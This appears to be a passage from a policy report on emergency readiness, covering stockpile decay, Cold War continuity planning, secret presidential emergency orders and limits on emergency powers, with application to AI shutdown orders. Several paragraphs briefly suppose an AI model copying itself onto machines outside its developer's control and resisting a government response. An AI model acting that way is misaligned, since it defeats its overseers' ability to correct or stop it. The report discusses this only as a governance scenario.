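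The vaccine maker Emergent received $330 million in public money before the government ended its contract in 2021, according to the Associated Press article *House panel alleges cover-up by contract vaccine maker*. House investigators blamed the company's problems partly on inexperienced staff and high turnover. They also found that workers had removed "hold" tags from suspect batches before a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspection.

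A standby plant has trouble keeping experienced workers because they have little to do. At the Baltimore plant, senior executives had heard for years that the quality systems were deficient, and the government awarded the contract despite warnings about the plant's readiness, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform (2022). More inspections would have helped only if someone had been willing to act on the findings.

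### The smallpox reserve

The smallpox vaccine reserve has done better. Gottron and Wyatt write that it has enough vaccine for a nationwide campaign. It has not been tested by a smallpox attack, so the evidence shows only that there is enough vaccine, whereas there were too few masks in 2020.

Steady funding is the most likely reason the smallpox vaccine stayed in stock. Between 2015 and 2021, about three-quarters of what HHS committed to medical supplies for threats other than COVID-19 went to smallpox and anthrax. In December 2019, HHS expected to spend $1.04 billion on those two threats in 2022. Congress gave the entire stockpile $845 million that year, not counting Project BioShield. Spending on the smallpox vaccine left less money for masks, and the vaccine would be of little use against a different virus.

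The United States let most of its stockpile of a newer smallpox vaccine, which also protects against mpox, expire before mpox spread in 2022. Two years later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that HHS still had not fixed the problems states had requesting and receiving supplies during COVID-19 and mpox, according to Government Executive's *Is the strategic national stockpile ready for the next emergency?* (2024).

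### The mathematics of readiness decay

Suppose an item fails at a rate of *r* per year and nobody notices until the next test. If it worked at the last test, the chance that it still works *t* years later is e^(−rt). An emergency can come at any point between two tests that are *T* years apart, so the chance that the item is dead when someone needs it is the average over that whole period:

chance that the item is dead = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ (rT)

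When *rT* is small, this is roughly *rT* ÷ 2, so testing twice as often halves the risk. Most preparations also need several things to work together. A ventilator, for example, needs power, a hose, oxygen and someone who can operate it. The table assumes that each item fails at a rate of 0.1 a year, that the items fail independently, and that people test them on unrelated dates.

| Time between tests | Chance that one item is dead | Chance that all five items work |
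|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 percent | 78 percent |
| 2 years | 9 percent | 61 percent |
| 5 years | 21 percent | 30 percent |
| 10 years | 37 percent | 10 percent |

A contractor now services every stockpile ventilator once a year, twice as often as the manufacturer recommends, according to *SNS held Ventilator Maintenance* from ASPR, the part of HHS that runs the stockpile. If ventilators fail at the rate in the table, servicing them every year instead of every two years cuts the share that is broken from 9 percent to 5 percent. Their real failure rate may be quite different.

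The formula is too optimistic about repairs, because it assumes that someone fixes each fault on the day of the test. Suppose that repairs take *D* years instead. The item works for 1/*r* years on average, it takes *T* ÷ (1 − e^(−rT)) years on average until a test finds it dead, and then everyone waits for the repair:

chance that the item is dead = 1 − (1/r) ÷ (T ÷ (1 − e^(−rT)) + D)

If items are tested every year but repairs wait two years for money, the chance that any one item is not working rises from 5 percent to 20 percent, and the chance that all five work falls from 78 percent to 33 percent. With a ten-year wait, an item is out of service about half the time, which is worse than testing it only once a decade and repairing it immediately. The masks were a case of a known gap left unfilled, since everyone involved knew that they had left the stockpile in 2009.

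Failures are often not independent either. A budget cut or contract dispute can stop maintenance of all five items at once. Many goods also don't fail at a constant rate. For example, masks that a government bought in one big order all expire at around the same time.

### What it costs to keep capacity working

Masks make a good example because they have a known price and an ordinary market. Suppose an emergency uses 200 million more N95s a month than factories normally supply. Greenawald, Moore and Yorio (2020) warn that demand for protective gear may exceed supply for three months or more while manufacturers increase production. To cover three months, the government would need to store 600 million masks. At the pre-pandemic price of about 85 cents each, they would cost $510 million. If they last five years, replacing them would cost $102 million a year.

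| Approach | Masks in storage | Yearly cost of replacing expired masks | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard and replace | 600 million | $102 million | Storage |
| Rotate through hospitals | 600 million | Close to zero | Storage, handling, and buyers for 120 million masks a year |
| Pay factories to be ready in half the time | 300 million | $51 million | Storage and the contracts with the factories |

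Rotation looks best for masks. A vendor stores the government's supply, sells the oldest items to its regular customers and replaces them with new ones. The 120 million masks a year in the example are about 8 percent of normal US production, so hospitals and builders could use them up. But HHS cancelled all its rotation contracts in 2017, saying they weren't cost-effective or didn't meet other goals, and resumed them only during the pandemic. Rotation also needs enough regular customers. The stockpile holds more of some antibiotics than vendors could sell before they expired, and almost nobody buys smallpox vaccine in a normal year.

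For products that can't be rotated, a cheaper step is to check whether they have really expired. The FDA has tested stored drugs for federal agencies since 1986 and lets them keep batches that are still good. As of July 2022, states and hospitals could not use this program.

In the example, paying factories to stay ready makes sense if it costs less than about $51 million a year plus whatever the government saves on storage. The military already buys some supplies this way. Its Warstopper program pays for spare manufacturing capacity, stores of raw materials, and contracts that keep production running at a minimum rate.

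Such contracts have to last long enough to justify expansion, because a manufacturer must first pay for machines and train workers, and one year of orders may not cover that. In January 2020 the head of Prestige Ameritech, an American mask manufacturer, warned HHS of shortages and offered to help, but HHS didn't take up the offer. When HHS proposed a one-year contract in May, the company declined because it was too short and looked for long-term deals with hospitals instead. Longer contracts are possible, and the Defense Production Act can help fund them, but Emergent's case shows that the money also needs conditions. For example, the government could pay a standby plant each year only after the plant has made a real product that passes inspection, preferably one with buyers.

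Surprise tests cost very little by comparison, at least for large stocks of identical items. If 11 percent of the ventilators in a warehouse don't work, a random sample of 30 will include at least one faulty machine about 97 percent of the time. A factory is harder to test because there is only one, so inspectors would have to order a batch without warning and check what it produces. ENISA could test the cyber reserve in a similar way by phoning its contractors on a Sunday night and timing their response.

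General-purpose capacity is often the best value, because it covers threats that nobody predicted and people can use it between emergencies. The companies in the EU reserve work on ordinary cyberattacks every week, so their skills stay current without public money. Relias Media's *As H1N1 pandemic flu stockpiles expire, hospitals turn to reusables* reports that some hospitals moved in this direction when their 2009 masks expired, by turning to reusable respirators. A reusable respirator costs more to buy but replaces many disposable ones.

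Equipment can still be less interchangeable than it looks. In 2009 some hospitals received N95 models that their staff had not trained with or been fitted for, and an N95 that doesn't fit lets air in around the edges. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, hoods from one brand of powered respirator didn't work with another brand's blower. Rotating the stockpile through hospitals would prevent many of these problems, because hospitals would already be using the stockpiled models.

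## What did secret Cold War emergency planning achieve, and at what price?

Auditors could trace the missing masks because the government let them see the stockpile's records. American preparations for nuclear war, which grew quickly under President Eisenhower in the 1950s, were much harder to check because officials kept nearly all of them secret. Officials dug bunkers, picked people to run the economy and drafted orders for the president to sign. The planning probably improved the government's chance of surviving an attack, but nobody knows by how much, because the attack never came. But Congress and the courts had almost no say over the powers in the draft orders, which included arresting people considered dangerous.

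### Minutes of warning

In the 1950s the Pentagon expected the president to have at least three or four hours to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to a declassified draft memo in the National Security Archive, a document collection at George Washington University. Missiles cut that to 15 minutes. The memo's author thought even 15 minutes was unrealistic, because a submarine could attack without warning.

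The Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization's *Federal Emergency Plan D-Minus* (1959) assumes that a Soviet attack has left 48 million Americans dead or dying, that nobody can work in Washington, and that many of the highest officials are casualties. Survivors could not build a telephone network or wait for Congress to debate a bill, so planners had to decide beforehand who would be in charge, where they would shelter, how they would communicate and what orders they would give. According to the White House's *[Defense] Emergency Action Papers* (1956), a top-secret paper for the cabinet, a 1955 national exercise called Operation Alert had convinced officials that the president also needed paperwork prepared in advance.

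### Bunkers and standby administrators

The main shelter for the cabinet was Mount Weather, inside a Virginia mountain 48 miles by air from Washington. Time's *Civil Defense Doomsday Hideaway* describes how crews worked around the clock for three years to turn an experimental mine into an underground town with its own power plant, hospital, reservoirs and broadcasting studio. They finished it in 1958. Staff there tracked everyone in line to succeed the president day and night, according to Time's *The Doomsday Blueprints*.

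Planners relied heavily on backups. Each of the most important agencies had three teams. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation, one stayed in Washington, and a second would go to Mount Weather in a severe crisis and take over if the first was destroyed. The third had its own site. The Federal Reserve kept a nine-foot wall of banknotes in a radiation-proof center in Culpeper, Virginia, to restart the economy.

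Congress had a 112,544-square-foot bunker under the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia. American Heritage's *Mr. Smith Goes Underground* describes its 25-ton blast door, which for years carried a sign warning of high voltage. Only about half a dozen members of Congress knew the bunker existed, so in an attack someone would have had to tell more than 500 others where to go, probably while the telephones were failing. The government gave the bunker up after the Washington Post revealed it in 1992.

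Eisenhower also recruited people from outside the government. On March 6, 1958, he signed letters that would put six private citizens, two cabinet secretaries and the chairman of the Federal Reserve in charge of emergency agencies, according to *President Eisenhower Designated Private Citizens to Take Control of the Government* (2004), from CONELRAD, a website on Cold War culture. Frank Stanton, president of the broadcaster CBS, would have run communications, and one of his vice presidents, Theodore Koop, would have run censorship. Fox News' *Eisenhower Had Plan for Continuity of Government* lists a Harvard professor for transport and a glass-fiber manufacturer for production, and Eisenhower's fishing partner was chosen for housing.

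These men lived in different cities, so one bomb was unlikely to kill them all. But they did little to prepare. The group met in July 1960 to discuss staffing, more than two years after the letters went out, and President Kennedy relieved them the following year.

The letters had no expiry date, and Kennedy's staff seem to have learned of them late. Eisenhower's staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, briefed Kennedy on emergency procedures the day before the inauguration (Goodpaster, *Memorandum for the record by Brigadier Gen. A.J. Goodpaster*, 1961). Yet in late May a Kennedy assistant was still alerting the national security adviser to the letters (History News Network, *ATOMIC SECRETS*, 2006). For those four months, private citizens chosen by Eisenhower held letters entitling them to run large parts of the economy in a crisis.

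### Would the leaders have escaped?

Mount Weather was useful only to people who could reach it. A 1962 Pentagon study of where the dozen officials in the line of succession spent their days and nights found that all of them were often within range of a single attack on the capital. It also found that a 100-megaton weapon would destroy any helicopter within 50 miles of the White House, a radius that included Mount Weather.

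In June 1977 the Federal Preparedness Agency tested an evacuation with a stand-in for the attorney general. The stand-in took eight minutes to get from the office into the air, according to a draft briefing for the vice president, also in the National Security Archive (1977). The briefer did not think the helicopter would have survived. Time magazine later put the flight to Mount Weather at about 20 minutes. At that speed, a helicopter that took off eight minutes into a 15-minute warning would be about 17 miles away when the missile landed. With only 10 minutes' warning of a missile launched from a submarine, it would be about five miles away.

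Whether people would show up in an emergency was also uncertain. Officials could not bring their families, and Alexis Johnson, a senior diplomat during the Cuban missile crisis, told Time that he had never taken the plan very seriously for that reason. Mount Weather's employees had one full alert, in November 1965, when a power failure darkened much of the Northeast and the site's director, fearing a nuclear strike, called everyone in. More than 80 percent came, which is encouraging, but they lived nearby and there was no attack.

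The 1977 briefer's wider complaint was that most agencies might falter in a dire crisis because their plans were inadequate. Congress's auditors agreed. Their report, *Continuity of the Federal Government in a Critical National Emergency: A Neglected Necessity* (1978), found outdated guidance, coordinating groups that seldom met, and reviews that missed the weaknesses in agencies' plans.

### The programs of the 1980s

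President Carter ordered a better system in *Presidential Directive NSC–58* (1980), published by the Office of the Historian. The director of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) then promised exercises at least twice a year, in a letter printed in the Office's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977–1980, Volume IV, National Security Policy*.

President Reagan went much further. The Black Vault's *National Program Office Project 908*, which relies on Wikipedia, says he created a secret continuity office in September 1982 and only a committee under Vice President George H. W. Bush oversaw it. Fox News, citing the Atlantic Monthly, describes a secret program to set aside the legal line of succession in a catastrophe and install a new president. Dick Cheney, then a congressman, and Donald Rumsfeld, then running a drug company, had key roles.

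The planners had a practical reason for this. After an attack, survivors might need weeks to establish which of the legal successors was alive, and the armed forces could not wait that long for a commander. But Congress had set the order of succession by law, and the planners were preparing to ignore it without telling Congress. According to an article reposted by CNDP, an Indian disarmament group, one participant recalled that they had also considered whether to reassemble Congress after a nuclear war and decided "it would be easier to operate without them". This is one person's memory of an exercise, not a signed order, but the planners would probably not have reached that conclusion if a few senior members of Congress had taken part.

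### September 11, 2001

The first hijacked plane hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m. According to the 9/11 Commission, it was 9:59 when a White House military officer passed on a request to start continuity-of-government measures. This was 22 minutes after another plane had hit the Pentagon and four minutes before the last one crashed. That was too late to affect the attack itself, though the measures could still have protected the government from further attacks.

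Communications worked badly, even though the government had spent decades and a great deal of money preparing them for a far worse attack. President Bush was in Florida that morning, and his line to Vice President Cheney in the White House shelter kept cutting out. Cheney's authorization to shoot down hijacked planes reached the air defense command at 10:31, but its commanders did not pass it on to the fighter pilots over Washington.

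Moving people went better. Helicopters took congressional leaders to Mount Weather that day, and Bush soon had 75 to 150 officials working in bunkers outside the capital. But this was a mild test, because Washington had not been destroyed and everyone in the line of succession was alive.

The public did not learn about the officials in the bunkers until March 2002. In 2007 the White House refused to show the classified parts of the continuity plan to the House Homeland Security Committee.

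### Orders waiting for a signature

Presidential Emergency Action Documents, or PEADs, are executive orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that need only the president's signature to take effect. The Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University that campaigns for more oversight of them, writes that none has been declassified or leaked. Outsiders know them only from lists, summaries and officials' notes.

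Plan D-Minus has the fullest list of the documents, sorted by when the president would consider them. "H-hour" was the moment intelligence showed that an attack was under way, even if no bomb had fallen. The president could then proclaim a national emergency, let the defense secretary set up military areas, and authorize the arrest of people considered dangerous to national security. Another H-hour order would create an Office of Censorship for messages crossing the border, while the domestic press would follow a voluntary code.

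The planners put two congressional resolutions in a later group of steps called reserve actions. One concerned the arrests, which would already have begun, and the other would declare war and ratify what the president had already done. Where no statute allowed an action and waiting for one would endanger the country, the planners meant to rely on the president's "extraordinary powers" under the Constitution.

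By 1977 the collection for a general nuclear war held 20 PEADs, which aides kept near the president and vice president at all times. One would suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review a detention. The briefer said the president would use it only if absolutely necessary, and that ordinary law would continue without martial law. This sounds milder than the 1950s drafts. Time reports that Eisenhower's vault held orders he had already initialed, including some that would have imposed martial law.

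Evidence about later drafts comes mostly from a review that George W. Bush's staff began in 2004. His presidential library gave the Brennan Center more than 500 pages about the review and withheld another 6,000. The Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) reconstructs the outlines of several documents from the released pages.

| Subject | Documented in early drafts | Documented in the Bush review | Still unknown |
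|---|---|---|---|
| Detention | Arrest of "dangerous" people (1959), suspension of habeas corpus (1977) | In June 2008 Justice Department lawyers were revising a document because of a recent Supreme Court opinion | What the document said before and after |
| Censorship | Office of Censorship (1959), with one draft withdrawn for revision by 1977 | Nothing that the Brennan Center reports | Whether any such draft survives |
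| Communications | An emergency agency to run them (1959) | One existing draft under section 706 of the Communications Act, and apparently three new ones | Whether any draft covers the internet |
| Travel | Control of people entering or leaving the country (1959) | Officials highlighted a 1978 law that lets the government restrict passports | Whether a draft goes beyond past travel bans |

The Brennan Center infers, very likely correctly, that the court opinion was *Boumediene v. Bush*, which in June 2008 let prisoners at Guantánamo Bay challenge their detention in court. The center also takes the revision as a strong sign that the old drafts suspending habeas corpus had survived. This is less certain, because a document that authorized detention without suspending habeas corpus could also have needed new wording after that ruling.

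The internet is a similar case. An official on Bush's National Security Council called section 706 "very broad" in a handwritten note. The note shows that the staff were interested in how far the law reached, but not that they had drafted an order to switch anything off.

Bush's staff added eight PEADs, bringing the total to 56, where it remained in 2017. Nobody outside the government knows what they contain today. William Arkin, who has studied these documents for years, noticed that the released pages deal mainly with civilian agencies, and he suspects that the military drafts are more highly classified. The subjects have probably widened since the Cold War. The Clinton Library's *Presidential Emergency Action Directives (PEAD)* describes nearly 7,800 pages of records on PEADs and emergency powers, covering topics that include immigration, export controls and the computer failures feared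 in the year 2000.

### What the secrecy protected and what it hid

Some of the secrecy was necessary. An enemy who knows where the successors are sheltering can target them, and the Greenbrier bunker was of little use once a newspaper had printed its location. A draft that says which telephone exchanges the government will seize first would be useful to a saboteur.

Mount Weather is a weaker example. Time reports that the Soviet Union was generally assumed to have always known the site's location and purpose. If so, the secrecy mainly kept Americans from asking questions. FEMA ran the site but left it out of its published budget, and the agency's head of congressional affairs told Time that he didn't know much about it. By Time's account, upkeep and improvements cost tens of millions of dollars over 33 years, which is modest for a national shelter, but without a published budget, outsiders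 couldn't check what the money bought.

Small mistakes lasted for decades. When Richard Clarke of the State Department arrived at Mount Weather for an exercise in the 1980s, the phone book on his desk was labeled with the name of Christian Herter, secretary of state until 1961. Martha Girard, who was supposed to publish the government's emergency orders from the bunker, carried an identity card that had expired in 1984 and practiced on an old manual typewriter. She told Time in 1992 that she privately doubted the system would work and worried that her participation gave others false confidence.

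Public exposure partly fixed some problems. After the press revealed in 1970 that the government had a standby censor, officials formally dissolved his unit, then quietly gave its duties to another office.

### The defenders' case

Defenders of the planning can point out that, as far as anyone knows, no president has ever put a PEAD into effect. The drafts gave presidents options without committing them to anything. Plan D-Minus stated that the president would decide whether to take each action and how far to go. Without drafts, frightened survivors would have written the orders themselves, probably with fewer limits. Eisenhower warned his cabinet that they would be dealing with people who were "absolutely nuts". Decades later, Goodpaster defended the appointment of private citizens, saying it gave some assurance that an enemy could not decapitate the government.

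Lawyers also revised the drafts. Agencies reviewed the 1977 set in 1976 and changed most of it to match new laws, and the Justice Department cleared the result. A withdrawal sheet from the George W. Bush Library (2022), a list of papers that archivists have held back, includes a two-page draft executive order with four pages of comments, evidently from someone who had read it closely.

This is a good reason to have drafts, but a weaker reason to hide them from Congress. Justice Department lawyers work for the president whose powers they are describing, and a court can't rule on an order that nobody has issued or seen. The revisions were also slow. The 1977 set went to the White House budget office in April and was still there in August, so the vice president was carrying outdated orders. And if a draft has stayed in a safe for 50 years, we can conclude only that there was no nuclear war.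 If one came, the president would have minutes to read orders that might affect millions of people, and Congress might not be able to meet.

Limited disclosure would keep most of the benefit of secrecy. The executive branch must already tell at least some members of Congress about its most sensitive covert operations, but no law requires the same for PEADs. The Brennan Center has found no evidence that the relevant committees have ever seen them. Senator Ed Markey's REIGN Act, first introduced in 2020, would require the president to share them with Congress. A separate Brennan Center report on secret law discusses independent oversight, time limits and a public index. An enemy would learn very little from an index that gave each draft's subject and legal basis but not its text. The government has published much of its planning before without obvious harm. The Federal Register's *Assignment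 of Emergency Preparedness Responsibilities* (1988) set out which agency would do what in a national security emergency, including a massive nuclear attack.

Outsiders may soon learn even less about PEADs, because almost everything they know comes from presidential libraries, which depend on the Presidential Records Act. American Oversight, a watchdog group that sued, reports that the Justice Department declared the act unconstitutional on April 1, 2026, and that the White House then made preserving records voluntary for its staff. DRG News (2026) reports that a federal judge ordered the White House Office and the National Security Council to comply with the act from May 26. By August the dispute was before the federal appeals court in Washington, according to American Oversight (2026). If the administration wins, future archivists may not have this presidency's PEAD drafts or even a list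 of them.

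## How have standing emergency powers been abused, and which limits hold?

As far as anyone knows, no president has signed one of the secret Cold War drafts, but leaders have often used their public emergency powers, so there is a record of what goes wrong. American courts have stopped presidents who exceeded such powers, but of two of the most important rulings, one took 55 days and the other more than a year, and an AI emergency might be over by then. The most useful limits therefore let an official act immediately but make it hard to continue without somebody else's agreement.

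### Four kinds of abuse

A leader can use an emergency for a purpose that has little to do with it. On January 20, 2025, President Trump declared a national energy emergency, saying the country produced too little energy. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026) describes how agencies used the declaration to keep coal plants open and cut back environmental reviews while the administration tried to stop new wind farms. Grist's *Trump vowed to stop an 'energy emergency.'* reports that keeping Michigan's Campbell plant open has cost Midwestern customers a net of almost $300 million. The energy secretary argues that the grid is strained and needs every plant. That is plausible given the demand from data centers, but it doesn't explain the administration's hostility to wind. Democrats have stretched emergency powers too. President Biden tried to use the COVID-19 emergency to cancel more than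 $400 billion in student loans, and the Supreme Court stopped him.

A state of emergency can also continue after the reasons for it have passed. President George W. Bush declared a national emergency three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and every president since has renewed it, according to Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*. Julie Myers Wood, who worked at the Treasury in the early years of a companion order on terrorist finance, wrote that nobody had decided to make that system permanent, but presidents kept renewing it because letting it lapse was "unthinkable".

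In 1975, Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi used emergency powers against her opponents. On June 12, a court voided her election to parliament because of campaign violations. Thirteen days later, on her advice, India's president declared an emergency over "internal disturbance". Police arrested opposition leaders that night, and the government censored the press and detained more than 100,000 people over the next 21 months. Germany's Weimar constitution allowed similar abuse through its emergency clause, Article 48. After the Reichstag fire in 1933, the Nazis used the clause to suspend civil liberties and arrest thousands of Communists days before an election.

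Officials can also act on bad evidence. In 1942 the US Army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them American citizens. President Roosevelt relied mainly on his authority as commander in chief, not on a standing emergency law. The general in charge claimed that people on shore were signaling to Japanese ships. The Federal Communications Commission and the FBI had investigated such reports and found no evidence for them, and some Justice Department lawyers knew this when the government defended its policy in the Supreme Court.

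Officials could abuse an AI shutdown order in all four ways. The order to Anthropic gave no reasons, so in June 2026 outsiders could not rule out the last two.

### Fifty years of American reform

The Senate committee that began the modern reforms was originally called the Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency, according to the final report of the Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers (1976). The name suggests that senators expected to deal with one emergency, but they found four: Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933, one of President Truman's, and two of President Nixon's (Little, History.com). The committee also counted about 470 legal provisions that gave presidents extra powers in an emergency. Senator Frank Church compared those powers to "a loaded gun lying around the house", according to The New Republic's *Congress Needs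 to Rein in Presidential Emergency Powers Now*.

Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the old emergencies and set rules for new ones. The president must announce each declaration publicly, and it expires after a year unless he renews it, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. Congress could originally end an emergency by a simple majority in both houses, without the president's signature. But the act never defined an emergency, so one exists whenever the president says it does, according to WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*.

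Until 1983, Congress could end a national emergency without the president's consent. That year the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case, that Congress can't make a legally binding decision without giving the president a chance to veto it. Ending an emergency against the president's wishes has since required a two-thirds vote in both houses. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and they could not override him. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, but Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

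The United States had 51 national emergencies in force on November 5, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). The oldest, over Iran, dates from 1979. Counting them all overstates the danger, because most of the 91 declarations in the Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* are for sanctions on foreign governments, criminals or armed groups. But the yearly expiry is a weak limit. The same list shows that the White House renewed a second Iran emergency two months late in 2018, and presidents have kept renewing it as if it had never lapsed.

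The law professors Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver want an emergency declaration to lapse after 10 to 14 days unless Congress passes a new law, EconoTimes reports. The Brennan Center prefers 30 days. The two professors think legislation will work only if courts also stop deferring to the president, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026). Congress has considered 30-day limits but not passed them, and Diamond expects Trump to veto any bill that reduces his powers.

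### How long courts take

The table counts from the day each president acted to the Supreme Court's decision.

| Measure | First court ruling against it | Supreme Court ruling | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truman's seizure of steel mills, April 8, 1952 | 21 days | 55 days | Steel companies |
| Trump's first emergency tariff orders, February 1, 2025 | 116 days | 384 days | Importers |
| Roosevelt's order behind the removal of Japanese Americans, February 19, 1942 | None in the *Korematsu* case | 1,033 days | Government |

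President Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court held that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power, and he returned the mills at once. Justice Robert Jackson warned in that case that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

Trump based his tariffs on emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). Lower courts had reached the same result in 2025 but suspended their orders during the appeals (online summary of *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*), so importers kept paying. Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* puts the tariffs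 affected at over $130 billion and adds that the administration imposed replacements under another law within hours.

A shutdown order would probably also stay in force during appeals. That would help if the AI system were dangerous, but a company wrongly shut down could lose most of its customers before winning its appeal. The Supreme Court has often sided with the government while appeals are pending. Trump had won 24 of 32 emergency applications there by October 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Former Prosecutor Warns Supreme Court Will Face New Democratic House Check*.

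Judges are much more willing to decide what a law allows than whether an emergency exists. Diamond writes that they often treat the existence of an emergency as a political question, and that nearly 100 powers require only a declaration. Courts have little to review under those powers. But where a law sets a factual condition, judges have sometimes checked whether it was met. A Trump-appointed judge blocked his use of the National Guard in Oregon because his determination was "simply untethered to facts".

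### Do legal limits matter at all?

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that legal limits matter much. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that legislatures and courts know too little and move too slowly in a crisis, so they defer to the executive. They count the National Emergencies Act among several laws that have barely constrained presidents. In their view, politics restrains a president instead, because he needs votes, allies in his party and a public that believes him.

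India's emergency supports both halves of their argument. In 1976 its Supreme Court ruled four to one that detainees could not challenge their imprisonment in court during the emergency. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi called an election in 1977 and lost. *Youngstown* is harder for them to explain because Truman gave up the steel mills during a war when a court ordered him to, although they can answer that he was already unpopular.

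Evidence from other countries suggests that the rules matter somewhat. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt report that about nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. They coded how easily each constitution lets a government declare an emergency and how much power this gives it. They then compared countries hit by natural disasters, adjusting for each disaster's severity.

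One study found that more people died in disasters where the constitution gave the executive more advantages, although the researchers had expected extra power to save lives. They think the most likely reason is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Basic human rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency.

*Autocratization by Decree* (2021), by Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, found that democracies were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The study covers 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016.

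Neither study proves that the rules caused the harm. Countries with ambitious leaders may write looser constitutions, and a democracy already in trouble may declare more emergencies. The findings also apply only loosely to the United States, because a president's emergency powers come mainly from Congress rather than the Constitution (Goitein 2025, *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*). A hostile AI system, unlike an earthquake, could resist the government's response, so extra executive power might be more useful against it. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a stronger executive will handle a disaster better.

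### Which limits slow the response?

**Narrow triggers** can delay a response by anything from minutes to days, because someone has to establish that the condition is met. In 1978 India changed one of the grounds for declaring a national emergency from "internal disturbance" to "armed rebellion" and required the cabinet's written advice. No Indian government has declared a national emergency since, though Posner and Vermeule would probably attribute that to Indira Gandhi's election defeat. A narrow phrase achieves little if nobody enforces it. American sanctions law requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat", but Trump invoked the law over a trade deficit that had existed for decades.

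For AI, the trigger could be copies of a model running on machines its developer doesn't control, which is the most serious warning sign in the sample response plan. Investigators could check this within minutes if they had good logs, but it could take days if they were still looking for the source, as they were in July 2026.

**Automatic expiry** doesn't delay the first order, but how well it limits a power depends heavily on who can renew it. Emergencies under the National Emergencies Act expire each year unless the president renews them, and presidents have extended emergencies this way for decades. Trump's replacement tariffs had a stricter limit. Everett (2026), in *Messy tariffs send Capitol Hill scrambling*, reports that the law allowed them for only 150 days unless Congress extended them, and that Senate Democrats promised to block an extension. In an AI emergency, the risk of such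 a limit is that Congress could fail to vote in time while the danger continued.

**Rising supermajorities** are meant to stop legislatures from renewing emergencies out of habit. Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor, proposed them in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The president could act alone only briefly, until Congress could meet and vote. Extending the emergency would then take a simple majority for the first two months, 60 percent for the next two, 70 percent for the two after that, and 80 percent from then on. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which every extension after the first needs 60 percent.

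Ackerman's rising vote thresholds also cause no delay at the start, but after about six months 88 of the 435 members of the House could end the emergency. That seems right for an order against one company's product but too risky if escaped copies of an AI model are still spreading. High thresholds also provide no check when nearly all legislators are afraid. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French National Assembly extended the state of emergency by 551 votes to 6, enough to meet Ackerman's highest threshold. Within weeks, officials had used the emergency to put climate activists under house arrest.

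**Requiring a separate body to declare the emergency** prevents leaders from giving themselves more power. In Germany, parliament normally has to declare a state of defense by a two-thirds majority. Gathering parliament could take hours or days, so if the country is attacked and the authorities can't act at once, the constitution treats the declaration as made when the attack began. An AI law could use a small technical panel instead, but even a panel on call might need several hours to review the evidence. Posner and Vermeule's objection applies here too, since a panel that depends on the executive for information will rarely overrule it.

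Prompt court review doesn't delay the emergency response if it comes after the order. A law could require the government to give a judge its evidence within three days, in private if necessary, and require a ruling within two weeks. American judges already review secret applications for surveillance warrants, so they can handle classified material. Some would still defer to the government, as the Supreme Court did in 1944 when it upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. But written evidence can show later that officials were wrong, as historians and lawyers eventually found in that case.

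**Compensation** also doesn't delay an order. It may speed one up, because a company that expects to be paid for a mistaken shutdown has less reason to resist. In 1988, more than 40 years after the internment, Congress granted $20,000 to each surviving internee. The tariff refunds may total about $175 billion, according to Fair Observer's *US Supreme Court Curtails Presidential Emergency Powers*. A developer that earned $50 billion a year would lose up to $2.5 billion in an 18-day shutdown like the one in June. The government should probably pay only if a reviewer finds that the order was unjustified, since otherwise it would reward companies for releasing dangerous models. Officials don't pay the compensation themselves, so it may not make them much more careful.

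**Published reports** take staff time but need not delay an order. They are weak unless someone has to read them. The National Emergencies Act requires both houses of Congress to meet every six months to consider whether to end each emergency, and Truthout reports that earlier reviews found no evidence that they had done this properly. Posner and Vermeule view disclosure more favorably than most legal limits, because a president who lets outsiders check his claims is easier to believe. This may be important in an AI emergency, when officials would be citing a danger people can't see to ask them to give up services they rely on.

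Of the limits on emergency powers, only a narrow trigger and a separate declaring body necessarily delay the first order. Letting an official order a short pause first, as with Rasser's 72-hour review, would avoid even those delays. A pause of a few days on false grounds would be expensive, but a company could recover from it.

### Could control of the strongest AI help a leader seize power?

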